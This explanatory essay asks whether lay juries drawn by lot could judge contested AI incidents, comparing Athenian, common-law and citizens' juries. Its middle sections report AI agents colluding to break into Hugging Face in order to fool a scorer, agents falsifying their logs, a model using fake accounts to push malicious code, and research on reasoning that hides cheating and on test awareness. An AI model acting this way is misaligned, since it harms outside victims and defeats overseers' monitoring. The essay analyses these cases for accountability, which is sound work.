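# Randomly Selected Juries for Contested AI Incidents: Can Lay People Judge Technical Evidence?

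## What a jury drawn by lot is, and what it would do in an AI incident

A review jury is a proposed panel of ordinary people, picked at random, who would hear the evidence about one harmful or alarming event involving an AI system. They would then say what happened, why the system acted as it did and whether its maker is to blame.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, in an environment the company believes is sealed. The agent escapes and breaks into another firm's servers, as agents under test did in 2026. The developer says the agent misunderstood its task. Outside investigators say it understood well enough and went ahead anyway, and the firm that owns the servers blames the developer for leaving an internet connection open. A jury of twelve, twenty or five hundred strangers must decide between these accounts,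 using logs, experiments and expert opinions of a kind most of them have never seen. How well they could do this depends a good deal on how the jury works, and the word "jury" covers bodies that have little in common except that their members are chosen by lot.

Sortition means choosing people by lot for a public task. In classical Athens, hundreds of citizens drawn by lot decided both the facts and the law of a court case within a day. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a small trial jury, summoned at random and then screened, decides disputed facts under a judge's direction. Citizens' juries, invented in the 1970s, hear experts and advise on policy but cannot decide cases.

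### A day in an Athenian court

Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC had no professional judges or public prosecutors, and litigants argued their own cases. *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* (Bers and Lanni) calls every participant, from the litigant to the presiding magistrate, "fundamentally a layman".

Each year 6,000 male citizens entered the pool of jurors. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, which describes the procedure of the late fourth century, a juror had to be over thirty, owe nothing to the state and still hold his civil rights. All 6,000 swore an oath. No complete text of it survives, and scholars regard the version in a speech of Demosthenes as a later editor's reconstruction. But Sørensen (2018), in *Hippodamus of Miletus and the Character of the Athenian Dikastic Oath*, treats two clauses as nearly certain, in which the jurors promised to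 vote according to the laws and according to their most just judgement. Scholars still dispute how far the second promise let jurors depart from the first. Sørensen thinks the duty to use their most just judgement applied generally, not only in cases the laws didn't cover.

Jurors were drawn by lot from the pool on each court day. Each man came to the entrance for his tribe, one of ten, with a boxwood ticket that bore his name, his father's name, his district and one of ten letters, and he dropped it into the chest with the same letter. A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest, and the ten men chosen hung up the remaining tickets in columns, five columns to each allotment machine. The machine, called a kleroterion, was a stone slab with rows of slots and a tube attached. The magistrate released black and white dice from the tube one at a time, one for each row of five tickets. The five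 men in a row were put on a jury if their die was white and sent home if it was black.

A second draw decided which court each man would sit in. He took a lettered counter from a vase, showed it to the magistrate and received a staff in the colour of the matching courtroom, so that he would be noticed if he entered the wrong one. According to Aristotle, the purpose was to stop anyone from packing a court with jurors of his choice. The presiding magistrates also drew lots for their courts, and another draw picked the jurors who would mind the clock and count the votes.

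The smallest panels had 201 members, most had about 500, and the most serious public cases had 1,500 or more. Each side spoke for a fixed time, which an attendant measured by letting water run out of a pot. In a private suit over more than 5,000 drachmas, each litigant had ten gallons of water for his first speech and three for his second. In a suit over less than 1,000 drachmas, he had five gallons and two. The attendant stopped the flow while the clerk read out a law or an affidavit. No trial lasted more than a day, and some private suits took less than an hour.

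The litigants decided what the jurors heard about the law. The presiding magistrate, also chosen by lot, did not cut off irrelevant speeches or tell the jury what the law was. Litigants looked up the statutes that suited them, and little except heckling deterred them from misquoting one. No one screened the jurors for prior knowledge of the case. Bers and Lanni quote the orator Aeschines urging jurors to trust what they already knew about the defendant over anything they were about to hear in court.

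The jurors then voted immediately, without formal discussion. Each received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He covered the ends with his fingers and dropped the ballot he wanted counted into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. A simple majority won, a tie went to the defendant, and there was no appeal. If the law set no penalty, each side proposed one and the jury voted again. A court convicted Socrates by this method in 399 BC, in a vote usually given as 280 to 220.

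One critic at the time, the town planner Hippodamus of Miletus, complained that the two-ballot system's all-or-nothing vote forced some jurors to break their oath. He wanted each juror to have a tablet, so that a juror who thought the accuser partly right could write down how far. Aristotle objected in the *Politics* that this suits arbitrators, who can confer, but that most lawgivers take care to stop jurors from conferring. Hundreds of separate in-between verdicts would leave nobody able to say what the court had decided. Sørensen suggests that lawgivers forbade conferring to keep the ballot secret. "Partly" is also a likely answer in AI incidents. A juror might find the developer careless in how it set up the test but not in how it trained the model, which an Athenian ballot could not record.

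### From summons to verdict in a common-law court

A trial jury is almost the opposite. A few people sit through a long hearing before a professional judge and must discuss the case with each other. Details differ between countries, so this section uses the federal courts of the United States as its example.

Courts draw names at random from state voter lists. As U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process* explains, they add other sources, such as lists of licensed drivers, where voter lists alone would not give a representative cross section of the community. The people drawn fill in a questionnaire on whether they qualify, and the court then summons some of them. At the courthouse, a group goes into the courtroom for voir dire, in which the judge and often the lawyers ask about their connections and opinions. The judge dismisses anyone who seems likely to be prejudiced. Each side may also remove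 a limited number of people without giving a reason.

Those who remain take an oath. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Handbook for Trial Jurors* describes what follows in a civil case. The lawyers make opening statements. The plaintiff calls witnesses, the defendant may too, and the plaintiff may call more in rebuttal. The other side's lawyers cross-examine each witness. The judge decides which testimony the jurors may hear, and sometimes sends them out of the room while the lawyers argue the point. After closing arguments, the judge explains the law, which the jurors must follow, but they alone decide the facts. They retire with a foreperson to discuss the case and try to agree. *Rule 48* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a civil jury to start with six to twelve members and to be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. A criminal jury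 must also be unanimous and normally has twelve members.

Some of the handbook's rules would need rethinking for an AI case. Jurors may not inspect the scene of an event on their own; if an inspection is necessary, the judge sends them as a group. They also may not rely on private sources of information, because the parties should have a chance to comment on every fact that matters. But the scene of an AI incident may be a program that anybody can open on a phone, and a juror who questioned the model privately would be doing much the same thing as visiting a physical scene alone.

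According to the handbook, jurors also "have no concern beyond that case" and break their oath if they decide it for its effect on other situations. A jury that distrusted AI companies in general could not properly use its verdict to send the industry a message.

### Citizens' juries

The purpose of a citizens' jury is to consider effects on other situations. Ned Crosby developed the method in the United States in 1971, while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury*, from the organisation behind the original design, recommends fifteen to twenty-four jurors and three to six days. Some experts give the jury background and others openly argue a position, but all of them must leave ample time for questions. Moderators keep any one juror from dominating, and the jurors write their recommendations in their own words.

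Later citizens' juries have grown. *Models of representative deliberative processes* (Česnulaitytė) reports that the average jury had 34 members and met for 4.1 days, based on data the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected up to 2020. Canadian and Australian organisers introduced a two-stage lottery. They post invitations to a random part of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters, and then draw again among the people who accept, balancing the group to resemble the wider public.

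The balancing is there because a small panel drawn purely at random can miss a whole group by chance. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, twelve people drawn this way have a 28 percent chance of including none of its members, and twenty-four people have an 8 percent chance. For an Athenian panel of 501, the risk is almost zero.

| | Athenian court | U.S. federal trial jury | Citizens' jury |
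|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 6,000 male citizens over thirty, then a daily draw among those who turn up | Voter lists and similar records; a summons is compulsory | Random invitations, then a balanced draw among those who accept |
| Usual size | 201 to 501, sometimes 1,500 or more | 6 to 12 in civil cases, 12 in criminal ones | About 15 to 45 |
| Power | Decides facts, law and often the penalty; no appeal | Decides facts; the judge states the law | Advises a public body |
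| Decision | Secret majority vote without discussion | Discussion, then normally a unanimous verdict | Discussion, then joint recommendations, often with a majority vote |
| Contact with experts | None that the court arranges | Hears witnesses whom the parties call and cross-examine | Questions experts directly |

### Contested AI incidents and the review jury

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, from AI hazards, in which harm might occur. The full definition of an incident, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers harm that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes directly or indirectly. This harm includes injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

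A contested AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or risked harm and the facts, cause or blame are disputed. This definition is broader than the OECD's "incident" because it includes near misses, but narrower because it excludes undisputed events, which account for most malfunctions. A review jury would look back at one such event at a time and make findings, much as a trial jury does. Its procedure could borrow from citizens' juries, especially the right to question experts. Depending on the jury's design, its findings could have legal force, go to a regulator as advice, or simply be published.

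No government, court or company is known to have convened such a jury. The nearest pilots and proposals concern policy. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury of Brussels residents who considered whether and how an AI system should share out electricity during brownouts, when power is short. They did not have to establish what a system had done. An earlier proposal, which The Living Library summarises under the title *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, would fill companies' and public bodies' ethics boards by lot. In June 2026 a report backed a citizens' assembly, a larger version of a citizens' jury, to give the public a voice on AI (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report*, 2026).

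The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that such assemblies should not handle technical incidents at all, because diagnosing an incident takes speed and specialised expertise, while slow deliberation is better suited to questions of values. Speed does matter in an emergency, and nobody should wait for a jury before shutting down a malfunctioning system. It matters less for a review jury, which would sit after investigators had done their work and failed to agree. The objection about expertise is much harder to answer.

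Ordinary trial juries already hear some disputes about AI, such as lawsuits over crashes involving driver-assistance software. But a trial jury considers an incident only if someone with a legal claim sues and the parties do not settle first, so a near miss that injured nobody may never come before one. The jury also answers only the questions that the claim raises.

### Why draw lots

The usual argument for sortition in AI starts with who would otherwise decide. DemocracyNext's *AI governance*, from an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects to leaving the technology to "a narrow elite or a small pool of people" who create it. This concern is stronger for incidents than for policy, because many of the people best able to explain why a model misbehaved work for its developer or a rival, have done so, or hope to. An expert panel would have to draw on them. Jurors chosen by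 lottery need no qualification, so the industry has no special influence over who serves. It would still have influence over who can testify, however, and a jury that depends on the developer's engineers to interpret the logs is less independent than it looks.

Resistance to bribery is the oldest reason for drawing jurors by lot. In Athens, a litigant who knew his 501 jurors in advance could secure the verdict with 251 bribes. If he did not know them, he would have to bribe more than half of the whole pool, some 3,000 men, before he could expect a bribed majority on the day. The panel was hard to bribe because it was large and because jurors learned their court in the morning and voted by nightfall. A review jury of twelve or twenty-four people sitting for a week or more would have neither advantage. It would need rules like those that protect trial jurors, who must report any outside approach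 to the judge and may have to stay together until the verdict if the case arouses much public discussion.

Another weakness of lotteries among volunteers is that people with a stake in the outcome have more reason than others to accept an invitation. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* reports that in South Australia, critics believed members of interest groups had infiltrated the recruitment for a citizens' jury on nuclear waste storage. AI company employees and campaigners against those companies would surely have a similar incentive to join a review jury. A compulsory summons removes most of the problem, which is a strong reason to recruit a review jury as courts do rather than by invitation letter, as citizens' juries do.

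Equal standing is another reason to draw jurors by lot. Bers and Lanni note that Athenians regarded the lot as quintessentially democratic. *How Prospective Jurors Are Selected*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the federal law that gives litigants a right to jurors "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community". If an AI system can harm anyone, everyone has an equal claim to say how much care its maker owed. That supports letting jurors decide blame. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide cause, because an equal right to judge does not make people equally good at reading a log file.

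The last argument is that the public would trust a jury's findings more than a company's or a regulator's. Bürgerrat's *Catching the deliberative wave* (2020) reports the OECD's conclusion that citizen participation in political decisions can build trust, and evaluations of the Australian citizens' juries found that participants trusted government more afterwards. All of this evidence comes from bodies that advised on policy, and none of them had to find against a powerful company on a disputed point of engineering. A developer that lost could still tell the public that twelve amateurs had misread the evidence, and trust in the finding would then depend on whether the jury had understood it correctly.

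## What the evidence about a model's behaviour consists of

Two incidents in July 2026 illustrate what a review jury would have to understand. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an Anthropic model tried to get malicious code into a real software project while being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body.

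People may dispute what happened in an event like this, what caused it, whether it would recur, whether anyone should have foreseen it, or whether the people responsible took enough care. Evidence that settles one of these questions is often useless for another. For example, a perfect record of an agent's commands could prove that it broke into a server without showing whether the next agent would do the same.

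### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading records and questioning employees.

OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to break into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later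 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. According to METR, they could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

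KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Investigators write that the agents "believed" or "wanted" things because the text the agents produced reads that way. Jurors would have to remember that these words summarise text, but could do so without settling whether a program can have beliefs.

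### The fake accounts

UK AISI asked several models to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers deliberately left internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

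UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run as an attempted supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches a victim through software the victim relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The project never accepted the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

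Even a basic count can be misread. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16 percent, but that is not the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, because one run could contain several. The share was ten in 122 (8 percent) across all the models and nine in 43 (21 percent) for Mythos 5 alone. All three percentages come from correct figures, and a lawyer for either side could choose among them. Bot Mutiny also describes the 122 runs as attempts at a single challenge, but Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes a passage from UK AISI's technical report that refers to two.

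### Logs and transcripts

An activity log is an automatic list of what a program did and when. A transcript contains everything from one run: the instructions, the model's reasoning text, each command it issued and the results. Logs and transcripts are the best evidence of what happened, but people can easily trust them too much because a machine made them and no human witness could distort the account.

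In the Hugging Face incident, METR found 96 transcripts out of about 1,300 in which an agent had falsified a command or a result in its own record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), describes these as tests that were easy to notice. In one, the false output was the word "SPOOFTEST". Neither account can rule out better forgeries that went undetected.

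The number of agents found to be interested in tampering depends on who does the counting and how. A strict search found clear interest in at least 20 percent of the agents. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring, gave about 50 percent. Jurors who heard only one figure would get quite a different impression from jurors who heard only the other.

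The records also had gaps. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, around 01:30 on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The starting date depends on what counts as the start. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's own investigation, dates the start of the main part of the attack to 8 July. In METR's timeline, the agents began talking to each other on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

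The larger difficulty is that most transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. METR could not read them all in six days, so it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch its analysis agents lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

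A juror in such a case would mostly see an expert's summary of a machine-generated summary of the log. Whether a court should admit the machine-generated summary is a separate legal question.

A search that finds nothing can also mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during hacking tests, and disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The second search is much better evidence, but in July a search of 141,000 transcripts would also have sounded thorough.

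### What reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text is the written working that a model produces before it acts or answers. To a lay reader it looks like a candid personal account, and some of it is frank. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". A third recognised malicious activity and decided to stay out of it. METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found only between three and six, none of which did so.

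This is strong evidence that the agents did not simply misunderstand their task. But reasoning text can leave out what drove the behaviour, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and its reasoning text should have mentioned the hint. Claude's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 percent. The texts that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, which could easily mislead jurors who take a long, careful explanation for an honest one.

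The same researchers then trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 percent of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

A more encouraging OpenAI experiment from the same year, reported by Baker and colleagues in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of two common cheats when it could read the reasoning text, and 60 percent when it saw only the actions and outputs. The two results are compatible because a model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, while a plan with many steps is hard to carry out without writing some of it down. However, when OpenAI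 penalised the model for reasoning text that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. Jurors would therefore need to know how the developer had trained the model before they could judge whether the absence of such text was evidence that it hadn't cheated.

Reasoning text can give a jury stronger evidence against an agent than in its favour. An agent that writes "this is out of scope" and continues has left good evidence that the information was available to it. A jury can conclude much less from an innocent explanation, or from no explanation.

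The UK AISI case depends on what the agent believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real and how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. A developer would naturally argue that a model which thinks everyone around it is simulated has made a mistake of fact, like someone who fires a gun believing it is a prop.

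UK AISI then studied the behaviour in simulated copies of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Similar results appeared in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. UK AISI also reports that telling the model outright that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

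This greatly weakens the mistake-of-fact defence. If a belief that the people were simulated had caused the attacks, correcting the belief should have reduced them. It doesn't rule the defence out, because a model's answer to a direct question is a separate output, and nobody can be certain that it reflects what influenced the model during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even where the reasoning text describes the situation as a simulation.

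Jurors should also know whether they are reading the agent's own words or a paraphrase. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning text, and METR had to paraphrase the others. METR clearly marks the paraphrases and the places where it was unsure what the agent meant, but a newspaper or lawyer repeating a paraphrase might leave those labels out.

METR also had an AI system sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. It listed an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, an interest in finding solutions for 89, and a wish to help other agents for 21, often listing several reasons for the same agent. METR's researchers had no time to check the sorting carefully, and a juror would probably assume that people had read and counted the reasons.

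### Replays, and six repeats in twenty

A replay means running the model again, in the same or an altered situation, and counting how often it repeats the conduct. A model's output is partly random, so the model may attack in one run and behave well in the next, and a single run proves very little either way.

Suppose that investigators replay an incident 20 times and the model repeats the conduct in 6. The observed rate is 30 percent. The underlying rate, which would emerge over many thousands of runs, could be rather different. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, and one standard way to find its ends is to ask how surprising the result would be at each rate:

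- If the underlying rate were 12 percent, only about one set of 20 runs in 40 would contain 6 or more repeats.
- If it were 54 percent, only about one set in 40 would contain 6 or fewer.

The interval therefore runs from about 12 to 54 percent. If the investigators had seen 60 repeats in 200 runs, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 24 to 37 percent.

If the conduct recurs in 6 of 20 replays, a juror may safely conclude that the original was not a freak event. If the underlying rate were 1 percent, fewer than one in ten million sets of 20 replays would produce a result this high. The replay reproduces one unusual situation, so a juror may not conclude that the model behaves like this in 30 percent of its ordinary work. At a rate of 30 percent, ten more runs of the same situation have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one repeat. Even at 12 percent,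 the bottom of the interval, the chance is 72 percent. A juror would therefore be wrong to reason that the conduct probably won't recur because 30 percent is less than half.

Altered replays give evidence about the cause. Investigators might add a clear warning to the instructions and find that the model repeats the conduct in 2 of 20 runs instead of 6, a drop of two thirds. Twenty runs of each version are too few to tell whether the warning made the difference, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the warning had no effect.

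A test that finds no misbehaviour has the same weakness. A model that misbehaves in 14 percent of runs will complete 20 runs without misbehaving about one time in twenty. Failing to reproduce an incident in 20 runs therefore does not rule out a serious problem.

The same arithmetic gives an interval of roughly 10 to 36 percent for the real figures, nine bad runs out of 43 by Mythos 5, if the runs were independent attempts under similar conditions. That range covers only random variation. Investigators may also have run a slightly different version of the model, or the model may have recognised the replay as a test and behaved differently. An expert who gives only the interval leaves out these possibilities, which may be the larger source of uncertainty.

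Outsiders can't replay the main model in the Hugging Face case. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which METR calls the "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but outsiders now can't get the best evidence on whether the conduct would recur. Even with access, rerunning a single agent would not be enough, because the attack grew out of contact among hundreds of agents and a faithful replay would have to recreate their interactions.

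### Test scores, and why newer models did better

A test score summarises how a model behaved across many prepared situations. Scores can show whether one model misbehaves more than another, and a low score before release may show that a developer had warning. UK AISI distinguishes most tests, which measure what a model can do, from tests for misalignment, which have to establish what the model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave. Jurors would need to understand this difference, because the institute calls the second task a significantly harder scientific problem.

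A model that scores well on a test can also cause many harmful incidents if it is run enough times. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If one in a thousand runs were harmful, a test of 200 runs would probably include no harmful cases, but 20,000 runs would produce about 20 on average.

UK AISI and Anthropic disagree mainly about scores of this kind. They agree on most other points, including what Mythos 5 did, the test conditions, and the need to explain both the model's behaviour and the test's design. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", harsher language than companies usually use about their own products. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differ on whether newer models behaved better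 because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and also stated more often that they were being tested. The attack rate might have fallen because Anthropic had improved the models, or because the models had become better at spotting a test. A juror who is asked whether the conduct would recur in ordinary use would need to know which explanation is right, and could not tell from a score alone. Replays that vary how obvious the test is would help the juror decide.

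The evidence is mixed on how much the test itself contributed to the models' behaviour. According to Cyber Daily, UK AISI said it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. But Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* notes that in some instances an agent went straight for the harmful method even when it had instructions for the intended one, so an impossible task can't fully explain those runs.

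Both investigators have a stake in the dispute. UK AISI designed the test and Anthropic made the model, so each might be expected to emphasize the other's role. To their credit, each also published findings against its own interest. A review jury would still want to hear from someone who had worked on neither the test nor the model.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining the calculations inside it, a field called interpretability. Their findings could be valuable evidence of what caused the behaviour because they don't rely on what the model writes about itself.

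A model can give a correct answer but a wrong explanation of how it got there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

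Jurors might wrongly treat such a finding as a brain scan or a lie detector result. Researchers choose the labels for the patterns they find, so a pattern labelled "deception" is an interpretation that experts may reasonably dispute. The methods also often fail. Lindsey and colleagues reported that theirs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were far shorter than the record of an attack lasting several days. For now, this kind of evidence can support or undermine an explanation based on other evidence, but it would be unwise for a jury to base a finding on it alone.

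### The developer's own records

Foreseeability and care depend on what people knew and did before the attack, and little of that appears in a transcript of it. The relevant evidence is earlier incident reports, security tickets, test plans, messages between employees, and records of who approved what.

METR's account of the weeks before the attack shows how much such records can matter. OpenAI has said that agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system that OpenAI used to supply them with software. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused the system to fail, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages the agents had left. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July,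 the agents were exchanging messages again.

A juror could conclude from this that OpenAI had clear warning and restarted too soon, or that it found a fault, stopped work, repaired what it had found and then resumed. To decide between these readings, the jury would need to know what OpenAI's staff understood on 7 July, which only OpenAI's documents and employees can establish. Jurors would also know that a disaster followed, which would make the earlier warnings seem clearer than they were at the time.

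There were also public warnings. The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies in a risk report earlier in 2026. The report makes it harder for a developer or tester to argue that nobody could have imagined agents breaking the rules of a test. It is weaker evidence that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on another company.

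A developer usually decides who sees its records, which limits their value as evidence. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and agreed to seven questions. OpenAI had asked METR to add one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report.

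METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. It also says that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice when their first data proved inadequate. None of this makes the findings unreliable. But METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, and a lay reader who sees the words "independent investigation" may suppose that it examined them and found nothing wrong.

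Later improvements are also easy to misread. Fortune reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning text and actions, which might look like an admission that the earlier monitoring was negligent. American courts generally don't let a party use later repairs to prove fault, partly because allowing this would punish companies for making them.

### What the states allege

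| Question | Most useful evidence | Hugging Face break-in | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Logs, transcripts | Broadly clear, with gaps and some falsified entries | Agreed in substance |
| What caused it? | Altered replays, reasoning text, internal workings, training records | Impossible tasks and contact between agents contributed; METR did not examine training | Test design contributed; the model's own justifications were often invalid |
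| Would it recur? | Replays, test scores | Outsiders cannot rerun the main model | It recurred in simulated replays; the reason newer models did better is disputed |
| Was it foreseeable? | Earlier incidents, internal warnings | Warnings from May onwards | UK AISI did not anticipate the extent or severity |
| Was enough care taken? | Developer's and tester's records, and a standard to judge them by | Outside METR's agreed scope | Internet on and safeguards off by choice |

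Governments have concentrated on the last two questions. In August 2026 Alabama issued a subpoena, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A coalition of 15 states made a similar complaint. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI told METR that the main model was a research model not intended for production. "Released" could mean that OpenAI put the model on sale or merely that it ran the model, and a jury would have to find out which before deciding how much care OpenAI owed.

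California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). To test that claim, a court would need to know what the safeguards were, what OpenAI knew about their weaknesses, and what a careful company would have done on 7 July, all of which METR's agreement excluded.

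Whether jurors would hear that evidence depends on the legal basis of the claims. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties and an injunction under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. A negligence claim for damages would ordinarily carry a right to a jury. If the state's case rests on the consumer laws, a judge alone could decide whether OpenAI took enough care.

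## Socrates' objection: nobody chooses a pilot by lot

Many people would prefer a judge to a jury in a case as technical as California's. The best-known argument for their view, about 2,400 years old, is that nobody would choose a ship's pilot by lottery, so nobody should choose a city's leaders that way.

### The argument in Xenophon

Xenophon, in the *Memorabilia*, his defence of Socrates, reports the argument as a charge that an accuser brought. According to the accuser, Socrates taught his companions to despise the laws of Athens by insisting that it was foolish to appoint officials by lot. Nobody would choose a pilot, a builder or a flute-player like that, even though errors in a craft do much less harm than errors in government. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

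1. Nobody would choose a pilot, a builder or a flute-player by lot.
2. The reason is that their work takes a skill most people lack, and a lottery takes no account of skill.
3. Governing a city also takes a skill most people lack.
4. Mistakes in governing do far more harm than mistakes in these crafts.
5. Therefore, it is foolish to choose a city's officials by lot.

The accuser stated premises 1 and 4 and took 2 and 3 for granted. Athenian democrats would have disputed premise 3.

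This testimony is hostile, since it comes from an accuser whom many scholars identify as Polycrates, a teacher of rhetoric who published a speech against Socrates some years after the trial of 399 BC. The accuser also claimed that such talk made young men violent, and Xenophon replies only to that claim. He argues that people who hope to guide a city by good advice avoid force, because violence makes enemies and persuasion gets the same results safely. He doesn't say that Socrates approved of the lottery, or that the accuser had misquoted him. The journalist I. F. Stone, interviewed in Clinton St. Quarterly (1979), took this silence as an admission.

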